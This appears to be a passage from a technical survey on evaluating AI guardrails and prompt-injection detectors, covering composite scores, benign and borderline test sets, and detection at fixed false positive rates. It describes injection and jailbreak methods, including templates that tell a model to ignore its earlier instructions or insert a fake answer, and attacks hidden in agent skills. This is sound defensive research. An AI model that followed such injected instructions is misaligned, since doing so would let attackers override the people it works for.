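Papers on guardrails often build their own composites. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, extended Llama Guard with a layer that decodes disguised prompts and with extra training on jailbreaks. They argued that F1 doesn't penalise excessive false alarms. Strictly, it does, through precision, but on their data the penalty is tiny. They collected 20,669 harmful prompts and only 2,000 safe ones, so a classifier that blocked everything would have an F1 of 0.95. In its place they proposed Overall Guardrail Performance (OGP), a geometric mean:

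OGP = √(detection rate × (1 − false positive rate))

Under OGP, a classifier that blocks everything scores zero, and the ratio of harmful to safe prompts no longer affects the score. But OGP is about as poor as the harmonic mean at showing whether a classifier tends toward missed attacks or false alarms, and it gives the strict and lenient classifiers the same score, 0.895.

DecipherGuard had an OGP of 96.44% and a detection rate of 94.05%, compared with 75.88% and 57.65% for plain Llama Guard. If each OGP uses the detection rate reported beside it, the formula gives a false positive rate of about 1.1% for DecipherGuard and 0.1% for Llama Guard, roughly a ninefold increase. That would contradict Yang and colleagues' conclusion that their system reduces false alarms while improving defence. The same calculation on the versions with one component removed shows that the increase came from the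 extra training. The decoding layer alone raised detection to 76.23% and left false alarms at about 0.1%.

The exchange may still be a good one. At 1 attack in 1,000, DecipherGuard would stop 364 more attacks per million requests and wrongly block about 9,800 more benign ones, or 27 for each extra attack stopped. A deployer can accept or reject that price, but has to work backwards from the composite to find it. (The safe prompts were also plain instructions from a training set for chatbots, so the rate on requests that resemble attacks is probably higher.)

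HiveTrace's public leaderboard of guardrails takes a harmonic mean within each dataset, another across the datasets in a group, and a geometric mean across groups. Each step stops a strong result from hiding a weak one, which improves on a plain average over datasets. HiveTrace explains that the geometric mean penalises imbalance more strongly. This is true compared with a plain average, but the harmonic mean is stricter still. After three rounds of averaging, a reader cannot tell from the final score whether a guardrail lost points for missing jailbreaks or for blocking questions.

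Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, took a different approach because their defence isn't a classifier. It inserts punctuation into prompts to disrupt jailbreaks. A language model graded every answer from 0 to 10 for how fully it met the request, so a high grade is bad on malicious prompts and good on benign ones. Their score adds two changes relative to the undefended model:

S = fall in the average grade on malicious prompts + rise in the average grade on benign prompts

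Measuring against the undefended model is useful because a defence gets no credit for attacks the model would have refused anyway, and adding no defence scores zero. The paper's averages give the following values of S.

| | Average grade, malicious | Malicious answers graded 8–10 | Average grade, benign | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.65 | 49.8% | 8.62 | 0 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 8.35 | 1.90 |
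| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 52.7% | 8.28 | 0.79 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 6.0% | 1.10 | −2.17 |
| Goal Prioritization | 5.98 | 54.8% | 5.70 | −2.25 |

AlcaTRAz beats RA-LLM, which randomly drops parts of the prompt, and Goal Prioritization, which adds safety instructions, on both malicious and benign prompts, so it would rank above them under any sensible weights. Its lead over Llama Guard depends on the weights. Llama Guard gains 3.18 points more than AlcaTRAz on malicious prompts but loses 7.25 points more on benign ones, so it would score higher if a point of safety were worth more than about 2.3 points of usefulness. Reš and colleagues call the equal weights a "reporting convention" and also report safety and usefulness separately.

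The separate columns also show a rise in severe harm that can't be seen from S. RA-LLM lowered the average grade on malicious prompts, but the share of answers in the most harmful band rose from 49.8% to 52.7%. It turned many middling answers into refusals and left the worst ones. A deployer who cares mainly about severe harm would see no benefit, yet RA-LLM has the second-best S. Even AlcaTRAz left 26.9% of answers in the most harmful band.

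Llama Guard does badly in both papers, for opposite reasons. In the DecipherGuard tests, it missed 42% of jailbreaks and almost never flagged a safe prompt. In the AlcaTRAz tests, it stopped nearly everything, including most of 1,120 ordinary questions from Quora. Reš and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their thresholds and implementation. Someone who read only the two combined scores would conclude that the papers agree about Llama Guard, although they describe very different operating points.

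### When a composite includes more than errors

Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, built a benchmark for attacks that an adversary spreads over many sessions, so that no single message looks harmful. Its headline score, CSTM, is

CSTM = 0.7 × F1(recall, precision) + 0.3 × buffer stability

Recall is the share of attacks caught before they do their damage. "Precision" here means one minus the false positive rate, so the first term is the harmonic mean from the previous subsection, not the usual F1. Buffer stability measures how little the detector's stored list of suspicious messages changes between scans. A stable list needs less computing.

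One detector in the test reads the full message log, while another, the coreset reader, keeps only the 50 most suspicious messages. The results below are from the benchmark's first set of scenarios.

| | Attacks caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 28 benign scenarios | Detection term | CSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 23 | 7 | 0.812 | 0.868 |
| Coreset reader | 25 | 3 | 0.926 | 0.775 |

The coreset reader caught more attacks than the full-log detector and raised fewer false alarms, but its composite score was lower. The full-log detector keeps no list, so it received a placeholder of 1.0 for stability, while the coreset reader scored 0.44 on that term. A third detector, which judges each session alone, raised 12 false alarms but still scored higher than the coreset reader, with a composite of 0.809, because it received the same placeholder. Azarafrooz calls the result "an accounting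 artifact" and directs readers to the detection term. He acknowledges that the sample is small enough that the differences in detection could be chance. More data would not remove the reversal, though, because it comes from the formula.

He chose the harmonic mean so that a detector that never flags or always flags could not score well. This works only for the first term. The second is added separately, so a detector that never flags anything and keeps no list scores 0.30. The coreset reader would score higher overall only if detection were weighted above about 0.83, and the paper lists the 0.7/0.3 split among its assumptions that could be wrong.

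The detection term also hides a difference between two kinds of benign scenario. All seven of the full-log detector's false alarms came from the 14 benign scenarios designed to resemble attacks, and none from the 14 ordinary ones. The false positive rate is therefore 50% for the first group and 0% for the second, but 25% when they are pooled. Azarafrooz reports the two groups separately alongside the composite score.

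### A leaderboard with one column

Lakera's Prompt Injection Test (PINT) ranks detectors by a single percentage (Lakera, 2024). Lakera Guard, which Lakera sells, leads the table with 98.0964%, followed by AWS Bedrock Guardrails with 92.7606% and ProtectAI v2 with 91.5706%. The table has no columns for misses or false alarms.

Neither Lakera's announcement nor the repository's README gives the formula, and the README refers users to a notebook for the calculation. The dataset has 3,007 inputs, and 98.0964% of 3,007 is 2,949.76. The number of correct answers must be a whole number, so either the score weights some inputs more than others or the dataset was a different size when Lakera ran the test. Balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on attacks and the accuracy on benign inputs, would fit.

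If the score is balanced accuracy, ProtectAI v2's false positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to 16.9%, with a detection rate between 83.1% and 100%. Even Lakera Guard's false positive rate could be as low as zero or as high as 3.8%, which would mean about 38,000 false blocks per million benign requests. A public chatbot could work with a rate near the bottom of this range but not near the top.

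PINT's dataset includes harmless inputs that resemble attacks, along with ordinary chats and documents, so a detector can't score well by reacting to suspicious words. Lakera keeps the data private to stop developers from training on it, and says that it doesn't train Lakera Guard on it either. But this also prevents outsiders from calculating the two error rates. Each detector has to return a yes or no, so its score depends on the threshold its developer or the tester chose. Lakera says the ratio of benign to malicious inputs closely mirrors what it observes in the real world, but doesn't publish the ratio.

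Lakera's instructions to customers are more informative than its leaderboard. Its *Confusion Matrix Benchmark* has customers count all four outcomes and calculate accuracy, recall and the false positive rate separately.

### When a single score is defensible

Two error rates are often not enough to rank classifiers. If one classifier detects more attacks and another raises fewer false alarms, ranking them requires deciding how much each error matters. Reš and colleagues compared four defences on 33 models and 22 types of attack, which makes 726 separate comparisons. That is too many to judge by eye, so choosing the best defence in each one requires a formula.

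Automatic tuning depends even more on a single score. The search that produced AlcaTRAz evolved 50 candidate rules over 105 generations and kept those with the best score. The score rewarded fewer harmful answers and shorter insertions but had no term for benign requests, because grading benign answers too would have required a second round of computing. AlcaTRAz still preserved usefulness. With a classifier, the same omission would lead the search to block everything, which even a crude penalty for false positives would prevent.

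A combined score also makes selective reporting harder. A vendor can advertise 99% detection and leave out the 19% false positive rate, but a score from any of the corrected formulas above depends on both.

A deeper argument for combining the errors is that nobody can really avoid it. Smits points out that any threshold in use is optimal for some weighting of misses against false blocks, whether or not anyone chose that weighting. A team that runs the lenient classifier when it could have run the strict one is acting as if a miss were less bad than 999 false blocks. Expected cost is also a single score, but its advantage over balanced accuracy is that its weights are visible.

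So a single score is defensible if it comes with the weight on each error, the base rate, and the detection and false positive rates behind it. A report could state that the lenient classifier detects 80.1% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and that at 1 attack in 1,000, with a miss counted as 100 false blocks, its errors do 21% as much harm as having no classifier. The figure is 110% for the middle classifier and 191% for the strict one. A reader who thinks a miss is as bad as 10,000 false blocks can recalculate and get 20%, 11% and 3%, which reverses the ranking.

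The weights don't have to be precise. Smits notes that it is hard to determine exactly how bad each error is, and that it can be enough to know which one is more important to avoid. In the example, a deployer only has to decide whether a miss is worse than 999 false blocks, which for most products is much easier than setting exact weights. For early development, before anyone has chosen a use or a threshold, he recommends the area under the ROC curve, though that measure has problems when only very low false positive rates are acceptable.

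## What benchmarks of harmful and harmless prompts show

Most published detection and false positive rates come from benchmarks with the same design. Testers collect fixed sets of attacks and benign requests, run every prompt through each classifier once, and compare the verdicts with the labels. Because the prompts stay the same, anyone can test a new classifier and compare it with the old ones. Testers usually run each classifier at its default threshold, which gives one pair of detection and false positive rates instead of a curve showing how the two change with the threshold.

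The results depend heavily on which attacks and benign prompts a benchmark includes, and the choice of benign prompts matters at least as much.

### Ordinary and borderline requests

A benign request may be ordinary, such as a request for a pasta recipe, or borderline, resembling an attack in wording or topic. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on 100 attacks, 100 ordinary requests and 100 borderline requests. The following counts are derived from their figures.

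| | Attacks flagged | Ordinary prompts flagged | Borderline prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 13 | 78 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 1 | 10 |

WildGuard's false positive rate is six times as high on the borderline prompts as on the ordinary ones. The test was small, and Zhang and colleagues say the gap exists but do not vouch for the exact rates.

An average over all benign traffic can hide this gap, as with the biologists in the section on base rates. If 1% of benign traffic were borderline, WildGuard would flag 13.7% of all benign requests, barely more than its rate on ordinary prompts.

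Both benign sets, even the "ordinary" one, came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic. WildGuard's false positive rate on everyday requests, such as those for pasta recipes, is therefore probably well below 13%. Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail set-ups on 805 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench. The highest false positive rate was 8.3% on the everyday instructions and 22.1% on the OR-Bench prompts.

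Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, an early set of borderline prompts, in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts containing words that often appear in unsafe requests, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, to catch models that pass the safe ones by never refusing anything. Cui and colleagues later built OR-Bench, which has 80,000 harmless prompts that seem toxic.

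Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, applied the idea to prompt injection. They compared how often each word appears in known injections and in ordinary requests, and kept words much more common in injections, such as "ignore". GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed irrelevant words, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and people checked the results. The finished set, NotInject, has 339 prompts.

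They ran several detectors on NotInject, on a more general benign set, and on attacks from two existing benchmarks.

| | Attacks flagged | General benign prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fmops | 93.5% | 65.4% | 94.4% |
| deepset | 91.5% | 65.9% | 94.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 97.1% | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 53.2% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
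| Llama Guard 3 | 28.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% |

The first four rows are the open prompt injection detectors that existed at the time, and none of them classified even 60% of the NotInject prompts correctly. Li and Liu call this close to random guessing. Accuracy on a set with no attacks can't show that by itself, because a detector that never flags anything would score 100%. Comparing it with the first column shows that Fmops, deepset and Prompt Guard flagged harmless NotInject prompts slightly more often than real attacks. ProtectAI v2 flagged attacks only five percentage points more often, so its output carries almost no information on prompts like these.

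Llama Guard 3 has the opposite problem. It almost never flagged a NotInject prompt, but it missed 72% of the attacks.

### Comparisons of many guardrails

Wang and colleagues tested their 13 set-ups against nine kinds of jailbreak, using between 100 and 1,000 prompts for each kind. They give few exact false positive rates, but their ranking chart rescales the OR-Bench rates so that the worst guardrail gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst rate was 22.1%. The other rates in the table are calculated from the chart, assuming that the best guardrail on this measure, a gibberish filter, flagged nothing. If it flagged 1%, the other rates would be up to one percentage point higher.

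| | Attacks missed, average of nine kinds | OR-Bench prompts flagged, approximate | Rank of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 2% | 1 |
| SelfDefend (Intent) | 36.1% | 9% | 3 |
| GradientCuff | 26.9% | 10% | 5 |
| WildGuard | 35.2% | 12% | 6 |
| Llama Guard | 70.4% | 5% | 7 |
| SelfDefend (Direct) | 42.5% | 22% | 8 |
| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 10% | 13 |

The table leaves out guardrails that score the finished answer, because their miss rates also reflect the model's own refusals.

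The ranking averages five measures, including delay and memory use. Prompt Guard ranks first because it is small and fast, although it misses most attacks. The version of GuardReasoner that reads answers let through 14.1% of attacks, the lowest share in the test, and flagged about 2% of OR-Bench prompts. It ranks eleventh because it is slow and needs a lot of memory.

Prompt Guard's average miss rate of 59.7% also covers very different results. It caught all 1,000 jailbreaks that users had shared online, but missed 94% of the attacks from a method called TAP and all 315 harmful prompts in Bengali. The average counts each kind of attack equally. Counting each prompt equally would give 49.7%, and a deployer whose attackers copy prompts from the internet might see a miss rate near zero.

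Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, tested 22 configurations on five benign sets and five attack sets. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the guardrails in the test. They report an F1 for each set but neither the size of the sets nor the error rates. If each set contains only attacks or only benign prompts, as their descriptions suggest, the rates can be recovered. On such a set every verdict that names the set's own class is right, so precision is 1 and

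share judged correctly = F1 / (2 − F1)

The table applies this to two benign sets and two attack sets. PHTest contains borderline prompts and No Robots contains ordinary ones.

| | PHTest flagged | No Robots flagged | WildJailbreak attacks flagged | SAGE attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 19% | 9% | 44% | 72% |
| Guardrails AI | 15% | 17% | 45% | 43% |
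| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 12% | 4% | 65% | 86% |
| Enkrypt AI | 15% | 4% | 73% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple prompt | 7% | 0.2% | 64% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 2% | 81% | 97% |

Azure has the best results on both benign sets because it flags almost nothing on any of the four sets. Bedrock's results here are moderate, but its F1 of 0.112 on another benign set implies that it flagged about 94% of the prompts. That set is a popular collection of role-play instructions for ChatGPT, which often tell the model to act as someone or something else, as jailbreaks also do.

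*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* covers newer classifiers, including Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ran the test in partnership with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron classifiers were included. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently. Each classifier judged 7,232 prompts: 1,699 from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and all 450 from XSTest. ToxicChat consists of real messages to a public chatbot, so it is closer to live traffic than most test sets, although about 7% of its prompts are toxic.

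The overall score is the plain average of the three F1 scores, so it depends partly on how common attacks are in each set. Artificial Analysis also plots the share of unsafe prompts caught against the share of safe prompts allowed, and advises buyers to choose based on which error would harm them more. It concludes that no single guardrail is best.

### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Kumar and colleagues make the stronger claim that any attempt to let less harm through must make answers less useful, block more benign requests or slow the system down. They call this the "no free lunch" hypothesis and conclude that their results confirm it, and that "every gain on one axis introduces measurable compromise on another".

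Moving a single classifier's threshold can't reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, but switching to another classifier can, and the paper's results include such switches. Gemini 2.0 Flash with the simple prompt did at least as well as OpenAI's Moderation API on all ten sets and better on eight. It took roughly twice as long per request, so this result still fits the hypothesis if speed counts as part of the trade-off.

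Enkrypt AI's guardrail did better than Guardrails AI's on all ten sets and was about seven times as fast. If this is right, it is a counterexample to the testers' claim, but the testers have a commercial interest, which is a reason to check the result independently.

Changing only a model's instructions can increase false alarms while either improving or worsening its detection of attacks. Asking Gemini to reason step by step raised its detection of WildJailbreak attacks from 64% to 81%, but also raised its false positive rate on PHTest from 7% to 30%. The same change raised Mistral Large's false positive rate on PHTest from 9% to 30% and lowered its detection of a set of advanced jailbreaks from 72% to 65%.

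The two versions of SelfDefend tested by Wang and colleagues also differ in their instructions. Direct looks for harmful passages in a request, while Intent first summarises what the user wants. Intent missed fewer jailbreaks on average and flagged less than half as many OR-Bench prompts as Direct. Most of its advantage in detection came from attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, of which it missed 13% and Direct missed 59%. On a separate set of 203 prompt injections, however, Intent missed 75% and Direct missed 51%, so Intent is better on both errors only when the attacks are jailbreaks.

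The development of InjecGuard is a cleaner test because Li and Liu changed one training step and kept the rest fixed. They started from a version that flagged many NotInject prompts. They then compared an established method for stopping a model from relying on shortcuts, such as single words, with their own method, Mitigating Over-defense for Free (MOF). MOF runs the trained detector on each token in the vocabulary separately and records which ones it flags. GPT-4o-mini then writes 1,000 harmless prompts containing those tokens, and MOF retrains the detector from scratch with the new prompts included.

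| | Attacks flagged | NotInject prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before either remedy | 76.0% | 35.7% |
| Established method | 65.5% | 13.3% |
| MOF | 77.4% | 12.7% |

MOF improved both rates. The established method probably improved the classifier as well as making it more lenient, even though detection fell by ten points to 65.5%. In the bell-curve model from the first section, raising the original detector's threshold until it flagged only 13.3% of NotInject prompts would have cut detection to about 48%.

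In *SKILLHARM*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report what they call a detection–disruption trade-off. They study attacks hidden in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads for a task. For 200 recorded runs, they had a language model decide whether to block each step the agent took. Some attacks caused harm during the same task, while others first altered the skill and caused harm when the agent used it again.

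| | Missed, harm in the same task | Normal runs blocked | Missed, harm in a later task | Normal runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4% | 42% | 12% | 40% |
| Sonnet 5 | 36% | 26% | 44% | 14% |

Neither model is better on both errors, and blocking 40% of normal runs would make an agent close to useless. The table compares the models at only one setting each, so it isn't enough to tell how much of the difference comes from strictness. For harm in the same task, GPT-5.6 Terra appears to be the better detector under the bell-curve model. If it were lenient enough to block only 26% of normal runs, it would still catch about 90% of the attacks, compared with 64% for Sonnet 5. For harm in a later task, the same calculation gives 64% for Terra and 56% for Sonnet 5, but that gap is too small to mean much with so few runs.

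The false alarms may also be overstated. Ning and colleagues count a run as normal if the attack did not succeed, so some of those runs may have contained a poisoned skill, and blocking them may have been right.

Even a perfect classifier would face some trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. A toxicologist and a poisoner can type the same question, and a classifier that receives only the question has to treat them alike. More context can separate some of these cases, which is one reason guardrails that also check the answer tend to raise fewer false alarms. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of "no free lunch", in which a deployer with the best available classifier and all the available context can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Most of the guardrails in these tests are far from that point.

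### Disagreements about what is harmful

False positive rates depend on how testers label the prompts, and testers disagree. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard gives a steamy romance scene between consenting adults as an example of a safe request. The detailed instructions that Kuamr and colleagues gave their language models forbid erotic descriptions. Flagging the romance scene would therefore be a false positive under the first policy but correct under the second. The second policy also forbids helping people consume alcohol, so, read literally, it would block a request for a wine recommendation.

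Testers often score classifiers with different policies against the same labels. Artificial Analysis ran each model as its developer documents. For one Nemotron model, this meant using a list of 23 categories that includes profanity, political misinformation and unauthorised advice. Models that accept a policy from the user received one written for the test, which explicitly allowed educational, fictional and news-related mentions of sensitive topics. That exemption covers many borderline prompts, so part of any difference in false positive rates may come from the instructions rather than the classifiers.

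The same problem affects miss rates. When Wang and colleagues tested jailbreak guardrails on prompt injections, Llama Guard missed 91% of them. Meta built Llama Guard to detect harmful content, and an injection that tells a model to ignore its instructions and write a poem contains none. A deployer who needs protection from injections should count these as misses, but they don't show that Llama Guard fails at detecting harmful content.

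Outright labelling mistakes matter most when the target is a very low false positive rate. If 1% of the prompts labelled benign are really attacks, a perfect classifier will appear to have a false positive rate of 1%. Borderline sets are especially prone to these mistakes because their prompts are chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. A benchmark with such errors can still distinguish a false positive rate of 13% from one of 78%, but it can't verify a rate of 0.1%.

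### Test sets that developers can train on

XSTest and ToxicChat have been public since 2023, so any classifier built after that may have been trained on their prompts. The Allen Institute for AI made both WildGuard and WildGuardTest, so WildGuard has probably learned from examples similar to those in the test, even if its training data included none of the test prompts. This can make WildGuard look better than it would on another organisation's data.

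The overlap between training and test data can be subtle, as it is with InjecGuard. Li and Liu did not train InjecGuard on NotInject, and they designed its training method, MOF, to work without any dataset of that kind. But for both MOF and NotInject, GPT-4o-mini followed the same instructions to write harmless sentences around one, two or three suspicious words. Li and Liu therefore trained the detector on prompts generated in nearly the same way as the test prompts.

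Results on other data suggest that this matters. Liu's 2026 test of detectors on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, described in the section on base rates, includes InjecGuard under its later name, PIGuard.

| | NotInject prompts flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 30.1% |
| InjecGuard / PIGuard | 12.7% | 29.5% |

On NotInject, InjecGuard raised less than a third as many false alarms as ProtectAI v2, but on the tool outputs the difference almost disappeared. The released model has a new name and may also have changed. NotInject measures one cause of false alarms, overreaction to certain words in short sentences. A detector can stop overreacting to those words and still raise false alarms on the long, messy text that an agent reads. Li and Liu also warn that NotInject may not represent benign requests in specialised fields such as healthcare and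 finance.

Keeping the test set private, as Lakera does with PINT, prevents training on it but also stops outsiders from inspecting the labels. Writing new prompts for each round of testing would avoid both problems but would make results from different years harder to compare.

### Refusals that the model would have made anyway

Some benchmarks measure how many attacks a classifier and a language model refuse together, so the classifier can get credit for the model's refusals.

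Zhang and colleagues counted the classifier's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. When a classifier blocks a prompt, the system returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so a tester can count the blocks by searching for that message. The remaining refusals come from the model. The researchers did this for WildGuard in front of two open models, with three different arrangements and 100 harmful requests in each test.

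| What WildGuard could read | Blocked by WildGuard | Refused by the model | WildGuard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last arrangement can occur in a benchmark whose records contain both the plain and disguised versions of a request, if the test software passes the wrong one to the classifier. It can't occur in real use, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also send the plain version. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of several other test systems and found that many made it easy to pass the wrong version, but they did not find a published result that this mistake had inflated.

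The share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm the classifier prevents, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the models alone. Without WildGuard, 39% to 60% of the disguised attacks succeeded. With it, the success rate fell by 9 to 20 percentage points, although WildGuard blocked 28% to 30% of requests. So between a third and two-thirds of the requests it blocked were attacks that would have failed anyway. These fractions are approximate because the models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt.

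The tests with images show that a combined figure can mislead in both directions. One system used a classifier that can read images and refused all 100 harmful requests, with 99 of the refusals coming from the classifier. Another used a text-only classifier and refused 91, with all of the refusals coming from the model. The text-only classifier never received the images, so it also flagged none of the harmless ones and would look perfect on a chart of false positive rates.

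A defence can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing nearly every request. Among the defences Zhang and colleagues tested with Google's Gemini models, the set-up with the lowest attack success rate refused 74% to 100% of comparable benign requests.

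## What tests at a fixed false positive rate show

When a benchmark runs every classifier at its default threshold, one can score higher simply because it flags more requests. The comparison is fairer if they all flag the same share of benign requests, because any difference in detection then comes from how well they separate attacks from benign requests.

To test a classifier at a fixed false positive rate, testers first choose a false positive budget, the highest false positive rate they will accept. They run the classifier on a set of benign requests and find the threshold at which it flags that share of them. With 10,000 benign requests and a budget of 0.1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. They then apply this threshold to a set of attacks and report the share it flags. Careful testers also apply it to a new set of benign requests, because the false positive rate may be higher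 there than on the requests used to choose the threshold.

Privacy researchers were already using this measure. In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in a model's training data, and a false positive is a record that the attacker wrongly claims was there. According to *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that such an attack can score well on average accuracy and still fail to identify a single training record at a realistic threshold. They therefore argued for measuring detection at low false positive rates, such as those below 0.1%.

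### Detection at one false alarm in a thousand

*PromptShield* applied the method to prompt injection detectors. Its benign data include ordinary chat messages and application requests, which combine a developer's instruction with text to work on, such as a passage to summarise. All of its attacks are in application requests, because people who chat directly with a model are unlikely to attack themselves.

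The team built most of the attacks from four templates. The simplest adds a new instruction to the end of the text. Another tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions before giving the new one, and a third inserts a fake answer to the original task so that the model moves on to the new one. The last combines these tricks. Others came from an existing attack framework and from HackAPrompt, a public contest in tricking language models.

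The team also trained its own detectors on 20,000 examples, about half of them attacks. It tested these detectors and five existing ones on roughly 24,000 examples from other datasets, with different phrases introducing the injected instructions. The table gives the share of attacks that six of the detectors flagged at each false positive rate.

| | AUROC | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
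| PromptShield, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, built on DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the larger PromptShield detector flagged 65.3% of attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard, the best of the existing detectors at that rate, flagged 9.4%. Size explains part of the difference, since the PromptShield detector has 8 billion parameters and Prompt Guard has 279 million. But PromptShield's DeBERTa version flagged 31.5% with only 184 million parameters.

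The comparison also favours the new detectors because the same four templates produced the attacks in both their training and test data, although the team kept the two datasets separate. The existing detectors had no such training, so the new detectors' lead should be smaller for a deployer facing other kinds of injection.

Prompt Guard's results also depend heavily on the test. At its default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 22.8% of attacks and 2.9% of benign requests. The team had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring false positives down to about 1%, which cut detection to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% detection at a 1% false positive rate on its own data.

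In Li and Liu's test, by contrast, Prompt Guard flagged nearly all attacks and most benign prompts. The two tests may have used different outputs. Prompt Guard has one output for injections and one for jailbreaks. The PromptShield team noticed that the injection output flags even harmless messages such as "hello!" and, after asking the developers, used the jailbreak output instead.

### High AUROC and low detection

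AUROC averages over every threshold, so it is a poor guide to detection at a low false positive rate. Prompt Guard has a much higher AUROC than InjecGuard, yet InjecGuard detects more attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The team also built a detector on FLAN-T5-base, a small Google model. Its AUROC was 0.971, slightly below that of the DeBERTa version, but it detected 70.7% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the DeBERTa version.

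As an extreme example, suppose all the attacks of one kind get the same score, and 94% of benign requests score lower. The AUROC is 0.94, because that is the chance that an attack scores higher than a random benign request. But the other 6% of benign requests score higher than the attacks. With a false positive budget of 5%, the threshold has to be above the attacks' score, so the classifier detects none of them. With a budget of 7%, it detects them all.

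*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal signals, using four open chat models and twelve kinds of jailbreak. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation with those of stored harmless and harmful prompts. On Llama-2, its AUROC was 0.942 for SAA, a jailbreak that wraps the harmful request in a template and adds a suffix. MTK detected 11.4% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

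At a false positive rate of 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over the twelve kinds. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks at that rate.

Changing how a classifier reaches its verdict can improve its average performance but reduce detection at low false positive rates. Chegini and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, then tested it with and without written reasoning before each verdict. Across their experiments, which also included detecting made-up facts, reasoning generally raised accuracy. With reasoning and the default threshold, the safety classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold to lower the false positive rate to 1%, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe texts. Without reasoning, the same model caught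 40.0% at that rate.

The cause seems to be overconfidence. As the model reasons, its probabilities become more extreme, whether or not its verdict is right. In one example, the probability it gave that a safe message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during its reasoning. Mistakes like this score as high as real attacks, so a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes many attacks.

Reasoning sometimes improves detection. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, checked answers to questions about Covid for made-up facts. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. It made few false alarms on this dataset to begin with. Averaging the scores from both modes raised detection to 79.2%, and across the datasets for made-up facts, this average generally matched or beat the better mode. Chegini and colleagues did not report the same test for safety classification.

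A score can also be too coarse for a strict false positive limit. When QwQ-32B output its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, without reasoning, it detected no unsafe texts at a 1% false positive rate on five of nine datasets. It probably reused a few numbers, so many texts had the same score and no threshold could separate them. Detection by the DeBERTa version of PromptShield similarly fell from 31.5% at a 0.1% false positive rate to zero at 0.05%, because the only threshold strict enough for the lower rate flagged nothing.

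Detection at a fixed false positive rate also depends on how similar the test data are to the training data. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* reports detection rates at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, averaged over three rounds of training on different samples.

| | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, same sources as in training | 74.4% | 94.5% | 97.2% |
| DeBERTa, new sources | 33.7% | 52.2% | 58.5% |
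| RoBERTa with rules, same sources as in training | 56.3% | 96.0% | 98.5% |
| RoBERTa with rules, new sources | 45.6% | 58.8% | 63.3% |

The second detector combines RoBERTa, another small language model, with hand-written rules for phrases that try to override instructions. On familiar data, DeBERTa catches far more attacks than this detector at a 1% false positive rate, but on new data it catches fewer at all three rates tested. DeBERTa's F1 (averaged over the two classes) is slightly higher on the new data, so someone choosing by F1 would pick the detector that catches fewer attacks.

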